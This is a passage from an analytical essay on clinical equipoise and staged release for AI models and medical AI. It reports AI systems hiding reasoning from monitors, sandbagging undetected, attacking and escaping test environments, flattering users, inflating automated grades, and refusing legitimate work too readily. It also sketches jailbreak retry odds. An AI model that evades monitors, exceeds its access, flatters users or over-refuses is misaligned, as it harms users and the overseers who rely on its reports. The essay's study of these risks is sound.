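Finally, the worst harm a general-purpose model could cause has no obvious limit. A faulty X-ray system can harm only the patients whose X-rays it reads, but a general-purpose model might help someone make a biological weapon. That harm wouldn't grow with the number of people exposed to the model, and it would fall mostly on bystanders. A long record of useful answers is very little evidence about that risk.

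### One model, three questions

Experts can still apply the test if they divide the question into parts. The answers can differ between parts, as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

For programmers, Astra can naturally be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in simulations of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, but programmers can quickly check the model's work by running the code, and discard it if it fails. Experts might well agree that Astra helps programmers.

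Misuse is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time and Sol 59 per cent.

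That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). The real figure may be much lower, because attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses filters and stricter refusals for suspicious accounts. But an attacker who succeeds with Astra could do more damage than one who succeeds with Sol. People defending computer systems can also use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Informed experts could reasonably disagree about which side gains more, so equipoise holds.

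Experts could also disagree about loss of control. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard security tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. With the usual safeguards off, Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. From these results, one expert could conclude that Astra behaves better than Sol, while another could conclude that Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect.

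| Question about Astra | Comparator | What experts might conclude | Would wider use settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help programmers? | An earlier model | They agree that it does | Yes, quickly |
| Does it help attackers more than defenders? | Tools that both sides already have | They disagree | Partly, if someone records attacks and repairs |
| Could people lose control of it? | Doing without a model this capable | They disagree | Perhaps not, if it can hide misbehaviour |

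Freedman's second condition is hard to meet in the last row. If one expert thinks the model is safe and another thinks it is hiding its misbehaviour, both would expect months of use with no visible problems. Releasing it more widely might therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Better ways of examining what happens inside the model might do more to settle it.

The developer can't release Astra for programming and withhold it for everything else, because programmers and attackers use the same model. It can partly separate the two groups by controlling access. OpenAI planned a broad release but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. This resembles the selective deployment of a skin app, except that attackers have a reason to pose as defenders. The risk of losing control of the model is even harder to limit to particular uses, since it could happen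 during any task in which the model uses tools. Agreement that a model is good at programming therefore shouldn't be enough to justify releasing it. The developer also has to meet the test for the most serious harm that the release makes possible.

### How companies decide now

Most leading AI companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. One example is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company tests its model, adds safeguards if the model reaches the threshold, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies. Nine used capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Several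 of those policies have since changed.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model at the higher "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company still used the framework's thresholds to judge Astra in September.

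Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches none of the thresholds. If the model reaches a misuse threshold, Google looks at how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model and what other public models can do.

Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard alone, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to delay a highly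 capable model if it has a clear lead, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk.

This argument changes the comparator from a world without the model to a world in which rivals release theirs anyway. That comparison may be realistic, but every company can make the same argument about its rivals. Anthropic has adopted rules that offer some protection against abuse of the argument. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and its board and a separate trust must approve the decision if the comparison with rivals played a major part in it.

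### Thresholds or a comparison of benefits and harms?

A company that relies on thresholds doesn't need to estimate benefits, which is useful because companies have an incentive to exaggerate them. It can also act on a dangerous ability in a model before anyone has been hurt, whereas a medical trial would have to wait for patients in one group to do worse.

But thresholds can treat very different models alike. Suppose that, with safeguards in place, two models pose the same small risk of helping someone make a weapon. One is a slightly better office assistant, and the other would help scientists develop vaccines much faster. A company that looks only at the remaining risk would have to release both or neither, while one that also weighed the benefits might accept the risk only for the vaccine model.

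Thresholds also leave out ordinary harms. A model could stay below all of them and still give millions of people slightly worse medical advice than they would have found elsewhere. Google and Anthropic have other policies for less severe harms, so a company that follows its threshold policy has dealt with only part of the decision to release a model.

The contrast has become less sharp. Anthropic must now publish a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. Google says its safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". But neither company's policy includes a method for measuring benefits or makes release depend on agreement among outside experts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. The company must obtain an outside review only if the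 trust asks for one, or if a model reaches the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public risk report leaves out important information.

Thresholds seem the better starting point for harms with no clear upper limit, because nobody can run a comparison that includes a catastrophe. Comparing benefits and harms becomes more useful once the company has good evidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

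### What happened in 2026

Governments and companies restricted several models in 2026, but seldom in a way that resembled a medical trial. In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

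Under the equipoise test, officials who withdrew a model would have to explain what evidence had made them doubt it, and what had changed by the time they let it return 19 days later. Export controls are a poor substitute for this test because governments designed them to keep technology from foreign rivals rather than to find out whether people are better off with it.

In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026) and slowed the model's release. The same month, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These decisions aren't clear evidence of expert disagreement. The companies were judging different models,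 and neither had all the other's evidence, so both could have been right.

Anthropic also had a model that it used heavily for its own work but did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release, so danger wasn't necessarily the reason.

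OpenAI released Astra in September but delayed its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. The company's head of safety systems said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, which can help a programmer but endanger everyone else, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

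In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for their monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

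The article's two dozen sources are too few to show whether the doubters are a majority, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But some researchers have also spoken publicly. In September, three from Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). One had just resigned, and another led the company's research on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

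An AI company's employees are among the few people who have seen its strongest models, so their doubts matter a lot under the equipoise test. If a reasonable minority of them think a model is too dangerous, the company can't claim that experts agree it is better. That disagreement alone doesn't justify releasing the model as an experiment, because a trial must also protect the people it exposes. A company that can't control a model in its own tests has little basis for promising that protection.

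### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some people want developers to meet a much stricter condition before they build the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build such AI safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. The Statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

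The Statement reverses the role that disagreement plays in equipoise. Suppose 60 per cent of the relevant scientists think companies could build a superintelligence safely and 40 per cent think they couldn't. That split would permit a medical trial, but under the Statement it would keep the ban in place. If the split became 95 to 5 in favour, a medical trial would no longer be ethical, but development might then be able to begin under the Statement.

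Its supporters have good reasons for the reversal. The Future of Life Institute argues that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent, and lists human extinction among the possible results. A trial that goes badly harms some of its participants, and other patients benefit from what the researchers learn. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. A sick patient also needs some kind of treatment, whereas humanity can carry on without a superintelligence. The supporters still want AI, and expect more limited tools to bring many of its benefits.

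Medicine also puts the burden of proof on the developer early. A drug company normally has to show regulators the results of laboratory and animal tests before it tests a new drug on people. But the company is allowed to make the drug in order to test it, while the Statement would forbid making the system. The most serious objection is that experts may be unable to agree that a superintelligence is safe until they have one to study, and under the ban they would never have one. Supporters could answer that researchers can learn a lot from weaker models and should first show that they can control those. The employees' accounts in Axios suggest that researchers can't yet do so reliably.

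Another objection is Bostrom's point that people die while they wait for cures. But the cures depend on the launch going well, and experts disagree about whether it will. A ban could also fail if only careful developers obeyed it, which is similar to Anthropic's fear about a pause. This is a reason to enforce the ban everywhere, and perhaps to doubt that governments can.

It is also unclear when a company would be breaking the ban. Models improve gradually, and may far exceed people in one field while lagging in another. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, but according to Mills, the companies' internal models still don't surpass people in virtually every field. Regulators would need to choose a threshold well below superintelligence, since a company might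 otherwise discover only after training a model that it had broken the ban.

Reversing the burden seems right for a system that could kill everyone and that nobody could roll back. Equipoise permits experiments partly because someone can stop them, and that might not be possible here. But the demand for consensus needs more detail. "Broad" could mean 70 per cent of scientists or 95, and the Statement doesn't specify what evidence should persuade them. Without these details, opponents could reject any evidence, and a company could claim a consensus because its own scientists agree.

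### Does keeping a model internal count as withholding it?

An AI company that withholds a model from the public may still use it all day, whereas a hospital that withholds an X-ray system leaves it switched off. Axios reported that Anthropic staff used Model 2 for coding, agentic tasks and generating data.

Internal use reduces misuse because strangers can't ask the model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, although employees still could and a thief might steal the model. Internal use does much less to prevent loss of control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

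A company that keeps a model internal withholds its benefits from the public but doesn't remove all of the public's risk. If wider use wouldn't increase the remaining danger, people outside the company could be worse off than if the model were released. The equipoise test should therefore apply to substantial internal use as well as to release, with the company's safeguards and monitoring counted as part of the system.

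Company policies cover internal use unevenly. Google requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, but its safeguards for models that could automate AI research also cover high-risk internal use. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI now has to monitor its most capable models during reinforcement learning. Constantin reports that this takes about 20 per cent more computing power. These rules are useful, but each company still decides whether its own model is dangerous enough for them to apply.

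Keeping a model internal also harms people who could use it well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, defenders can repair 100 a month, and attackers will have an equally good model in eight months. Defenders who get the model now can repair 800 flaws before then, but a four-month delay would cut that to 400 and leave 600 for the attackers to find. Releasing the model to everybody now would be worse, because attackers could start on all 1,000 flaws at once.

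OpenAI sells the tools that defenders would use, so it benefits from this argument. The argument also depends on keeping the model away from attackers and fixing newly found flaws quickly. But if those conditions hold, giving trusted defenders early access is better than full release or full secrecy.

Safeguards can keep people from benefiting from a model even after its release. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work by defenders. Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models partly because critics thought the first version refused requests too readily, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A developer that counts only the harmful requests its model refuses will therefore overlook the legitimate work its safeguards hinder.

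Patients may lose too, though they can sometimes benefit from a model without having access to it. Mathematicians can use the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using the version of Claude that helped to produce it. A company could use an internal model to look for new drugs and give any candidates to researchers to test in ordinary trials. Mills reports that some people favour an arrangement like this, in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for science and other fields. This could preserve much of the medical benefit while reducing misuse. But the company would choose which diseases to work on, and a patient who needed help understanding a rare illness would still have to rely on a weaker model.

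## What would a staged release built on these rules look like?

An AI company can release a system in stages instead of keeping it to itself or giving it to everyone at once. Drug companies widen the use of a new drug this way, with each step depending on evidence from the one before.

| Drug testing | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Tests on stored cases |
| Phase I: find a safe dose | Silent trial: the system runs on live cases, but nobody acts on its answers |
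| Phase II: look for signs that the drug works | Supervised use: people act on its answers, and an expert checks every case |
| Phase III: compare it with standard treatment | Comparison: random assignment, or sites that adopt the system in random order |
| Phase IV: watch for rare side effects after approval | Monitoring after release |

A silent trial is only loosely comparable to a phase I trial, which can hurt its volunteers. A silent trial puts patients at almost no risk, so a developer has little excuse for skipping it.

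McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, including London, explain the purpose of the early stages in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023). A drug helps only certain patients, at certain doses, on a certain schedule. Early trials find those limits, and a large trial then tests the whole package. An AI system needs a similar package covering its purpose and exact task, the standard it must meet, how it performs in different groups, the conditions it works under, and how someone will monitor it.

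Without those details, a good average score can mislead. One system for detecting respiratory conditions did considerably better on patients who already had a chest tube, which is a treatment for such conditions. It would have been less accurate before treatment, when a diagnosis was more useful.

McCradden and colleagues' main example is IDx-DR, an approved American system that screens for diabetic retinopathy. Its researchers decided in advance that it had to detect more than 75 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 77.5 per cent of those without it. In the trial, it detected 87 per cent and cleared 90 per cent. Ophthalmologists working under similar conditions had detected between 33 and 73 per cent of cases, so the first threshold was reasonable. But the trial didn't follow patients to see whether screening protected their sight.

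### Silent trials and supervised use

A silent trial can expose faults that don't show up on stored cases. Researchers at a children's hospital in Toronto had built a system to predict which babies with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that it scored 0.90 on stored cases, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On new patients, whose treatment did not depend on its predictions, it scored 0.50. The babies' ages and the proportion with a blockage on each side had shifted, and the hospital had changed its image format. After the team corrected for these changes, the system scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

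Supervised use then shows what people do with the system's answers. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by Baptiste Vasey and an international group of experts, lists what researchers should report about this stage, including how users learned the system, how often they agreed with it, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the system during the study. It is a reporting guideline, so it doesn't set pass marks.

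The IDEAL Collaboration, which works on how to evaluate surgery, sees the same problem in trials of new operations and of medical AI. Surgeons get better at a new operation with practice, so an early trial compares a technique they are still learning with one they have mastered. Doctors likewise need time to learn when to trust an AI system, so a randomised trial that begins too soon could make a good system look ineffective.

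### Criteria for each stage

In the next two tables, an asterisk marks a criterion adapted from published work. The others are new proposals that nobody has tested.

| Stage | Question still in dispute | Comparator and endpoint | Number of cases | Who decides on the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | Is it accurate enough to try? | Current practice; accuracy against confirmed diagnoses* | Enough to judge each important group separately | The developer and the first hospitals |
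| Silent trial | Does it work on live cases? | Its results on stored cases; accuracy and technical failures* | Enough to detect a serious drop in accuracy | The hospitals and an ethics committee |
| Supervised use | Do people use it well? | Each user's own first judgement; mistakes corrected and mistakes added | Enough for users to finish learning the system* | An ethics committee and an outside reviewer |
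| Comparison | Are people better off with it? | Current care; an outcome that matters to patients* | Enough to settle the disagreement among experts* | A regulator, after advice from a data monitoring board |
| Monitoring | Is it still better, and does it have rare faults? | The trial's results; mistakes in random samples and reports of harm* | Enough each month to notice a preset drop | The regulator, though any hospital may stop at once |

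| Stage | Expand if | Pause if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | It meets thresholds set in advance*, in every group that will use it | It fails in one group | Experts agree that it is worse than the comparator |
| Silent trial | It does about as well as on stored cases | Accuracy drops, or answers fail to arrive | The fault survives attempts to fix it |
| Supervised use | It corrects clearly more mistakes than it adds | Someone comes to serious harm, or users accept too many wrong answers | It adds more mistakes than it corrects |
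| Comparison | The benefit is convincing at the end, or crosses a stopping boundary early* | An unexpected harm appears | The results cross the looser boundary for harm* |
| Monitoring | Each wider step matches the trial's results | Mistakes pass a preset warning level | Mistakes pass a preset rollback level* |

A staged release suits systems whose harm grows with use. If a model could do its full damage even in a small release, the developer would have to study that risk in containment before releasing it.

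### Taking an X-ray system through the stages

Suppose about one chest X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, doctors on night duty catch 80 per cent of those cases, and a developer thinks its system would help them catch more.

The developer begins with 400 stored X-rays that show pneumonia, 100 from each of four makes of scanner. The system has to catch at least 85 per cent of the cases on every make. (A real test would also limit false alarms.) It catches 96 out of 100 on three makes but only 72 on the fourth, so hospitals with the fourth make have to wait, even though the system catches 360 of the 400, or 90 per cent, overall.

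Two hospitals then start a silent trial. In the first month the system returns no answer for 8 per cent of X-rays, because portable machines save their images in a format it can't read. The preset limit was 2 per cent, so the trial pauses for repairs. After that, the hospitals run the system on 3,000 more X-rays, 300 of which show pneumonia. The system catches 270 of these, while the doctors, who can't see its answers, catch 240.

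During supervised use, each doctor records a reading, looks at the system's answer and makes a final decision, which a radiologist checks within the hour. Out of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show pneumonia. The doctors catch 80 on their own. After seeing the system's answers, they catch nine they had missed and abandon two correct diagnoses, bringing the total to 87. The hospitals would have paused at five abandoned diagnoses. Nobody is seriously harmed, but by the rule of three, zero cases in 1,000 only rules out a rate of serious harm above about 3 in 1,000.

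Ten hospitals now run a trial in which a computer randomly assigns each night to the system or to doctors alone. The endpoint is the share of pneumonia patients who start the right treatment before morning. The trial needs 800 such patients in each group, which takes 80 nights at 200 X-rays a night across the ten hospitals. Halfway through, the share is 86 per cent with the system and 80 per cent without it (p = 0.02). Stopping early under an O'Brien-Fleming boundary with two looks would require a p-value below about 0.005, so the board lets the trial continue. The final figures are 87 and 80 per cent, a difference of seven percentage points with a margin of error of about four.

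Deaths would be a better endpoint, but detecting a fall in the death rate from 8 to 7 per cent would take about 15,000 pneumonia patients in each group. The board therefore monitors deaths only for signs of harm.

The regulator lets the system spread to 30 hospitals and then to 100. Radiologists recheck a random 5 per cent of the 60,000 X-rays taken each month, a sample with about 300 pneumonia cases. At the trial's rate, doctors using the system should miss about 39 of these. If they miss 51 or more in a month, which would happen by chance about once in three years, the regulator pauses the expansion. If they miss 60 or more, they are doing no better than doctors alone, and the hospitals switch the system off.

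### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo already uses a similar scheme for its cars. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) reports that the company repeats the same review before it releases a safety-relevant software update, expands to a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that this review uses. Several concern driving. For example, Waymo puts its software through simulated conflicts and compares the outcomes with those of a reference driver, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo also predicts how often the car will crash, break traffic rules or block other vehicles, and separately assesses its behavior near pedestrians and cyclists. Other criteria cover matters such as cybersecurity, unresolved bugs and the monitoring of cars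 already on the road.

When Waymo approves a new version, it also decides how quickly to introduce it, how many miles the fleet may drive with it and how to divide those miles among cities. Waymo described some of its stages in 2026. In July it was testing a new vehicle with specialists on board and preparing to open service in four new cities to employees first and the public later. In Houston it began carrying people from a waiting list in February and opened to everyone in August, after more than 100,000 people from the list had ridden.

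Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo sets its own targets before each review, and everyone who approves them works for Waymo. No criterion automatically overrides the others, although single events have blocked releases.

This makes the construction-zone incidents hard for outsiders to interpret. Perhaps Waymo released its cars even though they had missed a target for closed lanes, or perhaps the target was too lenient or didn't exist. These failures would need different remedies, and outsiders could tell which one occurred if Waymo published its targets before each expansion.

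### Utah's prescription pilot

In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It asks the patient about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

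The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases for AI prescription renewals. In the first, doctors check every renewal for 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, they check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reaches the pharmacy. In the third, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Mello, a professor of health policy and law, sees meaningful safeguards in this plan.

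Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. A second doctor reviewed the other 9 per cent and accepted about two thirds. Neither doctor accepted the remaining 3 per cent of recommended renewals on the information the AI had gathered. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious 31 per cent of the time.

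The agreement doesn't specify whether these results are good enough for the next phase. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often it agrees with doctors, but not what rate would count as a pass. Someone could therefore use the 97 per cent to argue for expanding the pilot or the other 3 per cent to argue for stopping it.

The patient numbers are also small for the range of drugs the AI may renew. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, so the first 250 patients average little more than one per drug. The list includes vitamin D, for which a mistaken renewal would seldom matter, but also blood thinners and flecainide, one of the drugs that killed patients in CAST. A good record with low-risk drugs is weak evidence of safety with the riskier ones. Setting separate thresholds for the riskier drugs, or adding them later, would be safer.

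Utah also went without some useful evidence. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the clinician gave the same main diagnosis 81 per cent of the time, but diagnosing a new illness is a different task from renewing a prescription. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also has no silent phase, in which doctors would decide without seeing the AI's answer. Instead, they review a decision the AI has already made, and may go along with it more readily than they should.

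Agreement with doctors also doesn't show whether patients are better off. Some people run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment, and for them the alternative to the service is going without. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, since it had left most of those measurements for later phases. Utah could get that evidence by offering the service to eligible patients in random order and comparing how many days patients with access and those still waiting went without medicine.

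The pilot also shows why it must be clear before launch who decides. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't waive rules without the agency that regulates the industry. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which only advises that agency, complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal.

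That was a fair reason to continue phase one, but it won't apply in phase two, when patients will get their medicine before a doctor has reviewed the case. If most of the board still objects then, the state will need evidence to answer the objection. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board, and the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so officials don't seem to be rushing.

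The share of renewals that doctors will check in phase two needs settling first. The agreement requires them to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 per cent of cases. If each patient had one renewal and doctors found no dangerous mistakes, checking all 1,000 would rule out a dangerous-mistake rate above about 0.3 per cent, while checking 100 would rule out only a rate above 3 per cent.

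### The update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users, praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and it finished in about a day.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its standard tests and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it released the update because of the good test and trial results. It had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

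OpenAI did try the update on a few people first, but this didn't help because the trial measured approval instead of usefulness. A thumbs-up is a surrogate endpoint for usefulness, and flattery can increase approval while making the model less useful. A trial with a million more users would have measured approval more precisely but still missed the problem.

The testers' unease should have been enough to pause the release. A vague worry is poor evidence that an update is harmful, but pausing would have meant only a short delay for OpenAI, since users already had a working model. OpenAI later said it would block releases over problems of this kind even when its metrics looked good.

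The rollback worked well, and it was possible because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers. But it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

### Is staging worthwhile for small advances?

*Staged release*, a forum post about AI companies, doubts that staging adds much. The term goes back to 2019, when OpenAI published four versions of its model GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, and looked for misuse along the way. Since then, the post argues, few releases have been much more capable than the models people already had, so there is little to gain from making the increase in capability more gradual. A company that tests its models well, leaves a safety margin and monitors for misuse may not need stages.

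The post makes two exceptions: staging matters more once a small advance could make a catastrophe possible, and if companies are bad at testing and monitoring, which it says they probably are. The first exception now looks important because OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

The objection is right that a company shipping an update every week can't run a trial for each one. But an update that adds little ability can still change behaviour a lot, as the GPT-4o update did. Small losses can also add up. Suppose the hospitals accept any update to the X-ray system that lowers the share of pneumonia cases caught by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. After seven such updates, their doctors could be back to the 80 per cent they caught without the system. The hospitals should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the trial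 as well as with the previous one.

A minor update can move through the stages in days if the developer can reverse it quickly. It might run silently for a night, then at a few hospitals for a week, and then everywhere. The developer should return to supervised use when an update changes what people do with the answers, such as when the system starts sending patients home without a doctor's reading.

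### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer of medical AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA along with its device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test and introduce them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

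The plan might be for the developer to retrain the X-ray system on images from the fourth make of scanner, and release the new version if it catches at least 85 per cent of pneumonia cases on that make and does no worse on the others. Looking for broken ribs as well would be a new use and would normally need a new application.

Setting thresholds in advance fits the equipoise test well, because experts can argue about them before anyone knows which version will pass. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer often can't predict what an update will change.

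The tests in such a plan can also become less reliable with repeated use. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when developers use one AI model to grade another. Suppose an AI system writes notes on doctors' appointments and leaves out that the doctor told a patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. If the grading model doesn't check for missing instructions, the note passes. If the developer then keeps whichever version of the system earns the highest grades, such omissions may become more common while the grades go up. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, though in that case users gave the grades.

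Grading models can miss serious errors. In one study, they passed at least 89 per cent of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

Test results can mislead if developers use the same cases too often, even when the grading is perfect. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the X-ray system on the same 400 cases, and each version has a true detection rate of 90 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best one will appear to catch nearly 93 per cent by luck alone.

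Abou Mrad and colleagues would therefore keep a sealed set of cases that nobody has used in development. Independent assessors would use criteria set beforehand to compare the new and old versions on these cases, without knowing which was which. Once the developer uses the results to guide further changes, the set is no longer independent, so the developer needs fresh cases or strict limits on what it learns from each test. The developer would also decide in advance how large a drop in clinical performance would make it roll back the update, even if the grading model's scores had improved.

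They would ask for more evidence when an update could do more harm, reach more patients or be harder to reverse. A narrow, low-risk change might need only the sealed comparison and a monitored release, while a broad and risky one would need testing with real patients. They acknowledge that these are proposals, and nobody yet knows how well this approach would work. Sealed cases also can't show how doctors will react to a new version, so the X-ray developer would still need its week at a few hospitals.

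### Keeping some patients off a tool that works

If the X-ray trial succeeds and every hospital adopts the system, researchers will have no comparison group and will find it harder to tell whether the system still helps. For systems that predict illness, success can also spoil the data they learn from.

Suppose a system correctly estimates that a group of patients has a 40 per cent risk of an emergency admission. Their doctors respond with extra care, and only 10 per cent are admitted. If the developer retrains the system on these records, it will learn to predict a 10 per cent risk for similar patients. Doctors will then stop giving the extra care, and the risk will return to 40 per cent.

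One solution is to withhold risk scores from a "hold-out set" of patients, an approach Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. These patients can get all the same treatments as others, but their doctors have to judge the risk without a score. The developer retrains the system only on the hold-out patients' records.

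Clinical equipoise can't justify withholding scores from a hold-out set of patients for long. If experts agree that the scores help, they aren't in equipoise, and the patients without scores are getting worse care. And if the scores don't help, the system isn't needed. Chislett and colleagues accept this but defend hold-out sets because, without one, the scores may become less accurate for everybody, including the patients who would have been held out.

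Chislett and colleagues compare SPARRA and the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA predicts the risk that a patient in Scotland will need an emergency admission within a year. Family doctors treat its score as one piece of information among many, and a patient without a score probably loses little. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which can kill within hours. Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out set could be defensible for SPARRA but would be a gross violation of research ethics for the sepsis model, even with consent.

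A made-up example shows why the first case is tempting. Suppose a system like SPARRA covers a million people and prevents two admissions a year for every 1,000 patients. Holding out 5,000 of them would lead to 10 extra admissions a year. If the system would lose a tenth of its benefit without the holdout, because it learned from distorted records, there would be about 200 extra admissions a year instead. But the 10 patients would be harmed for everyone else's benefit, and most of them wouldn't know it.

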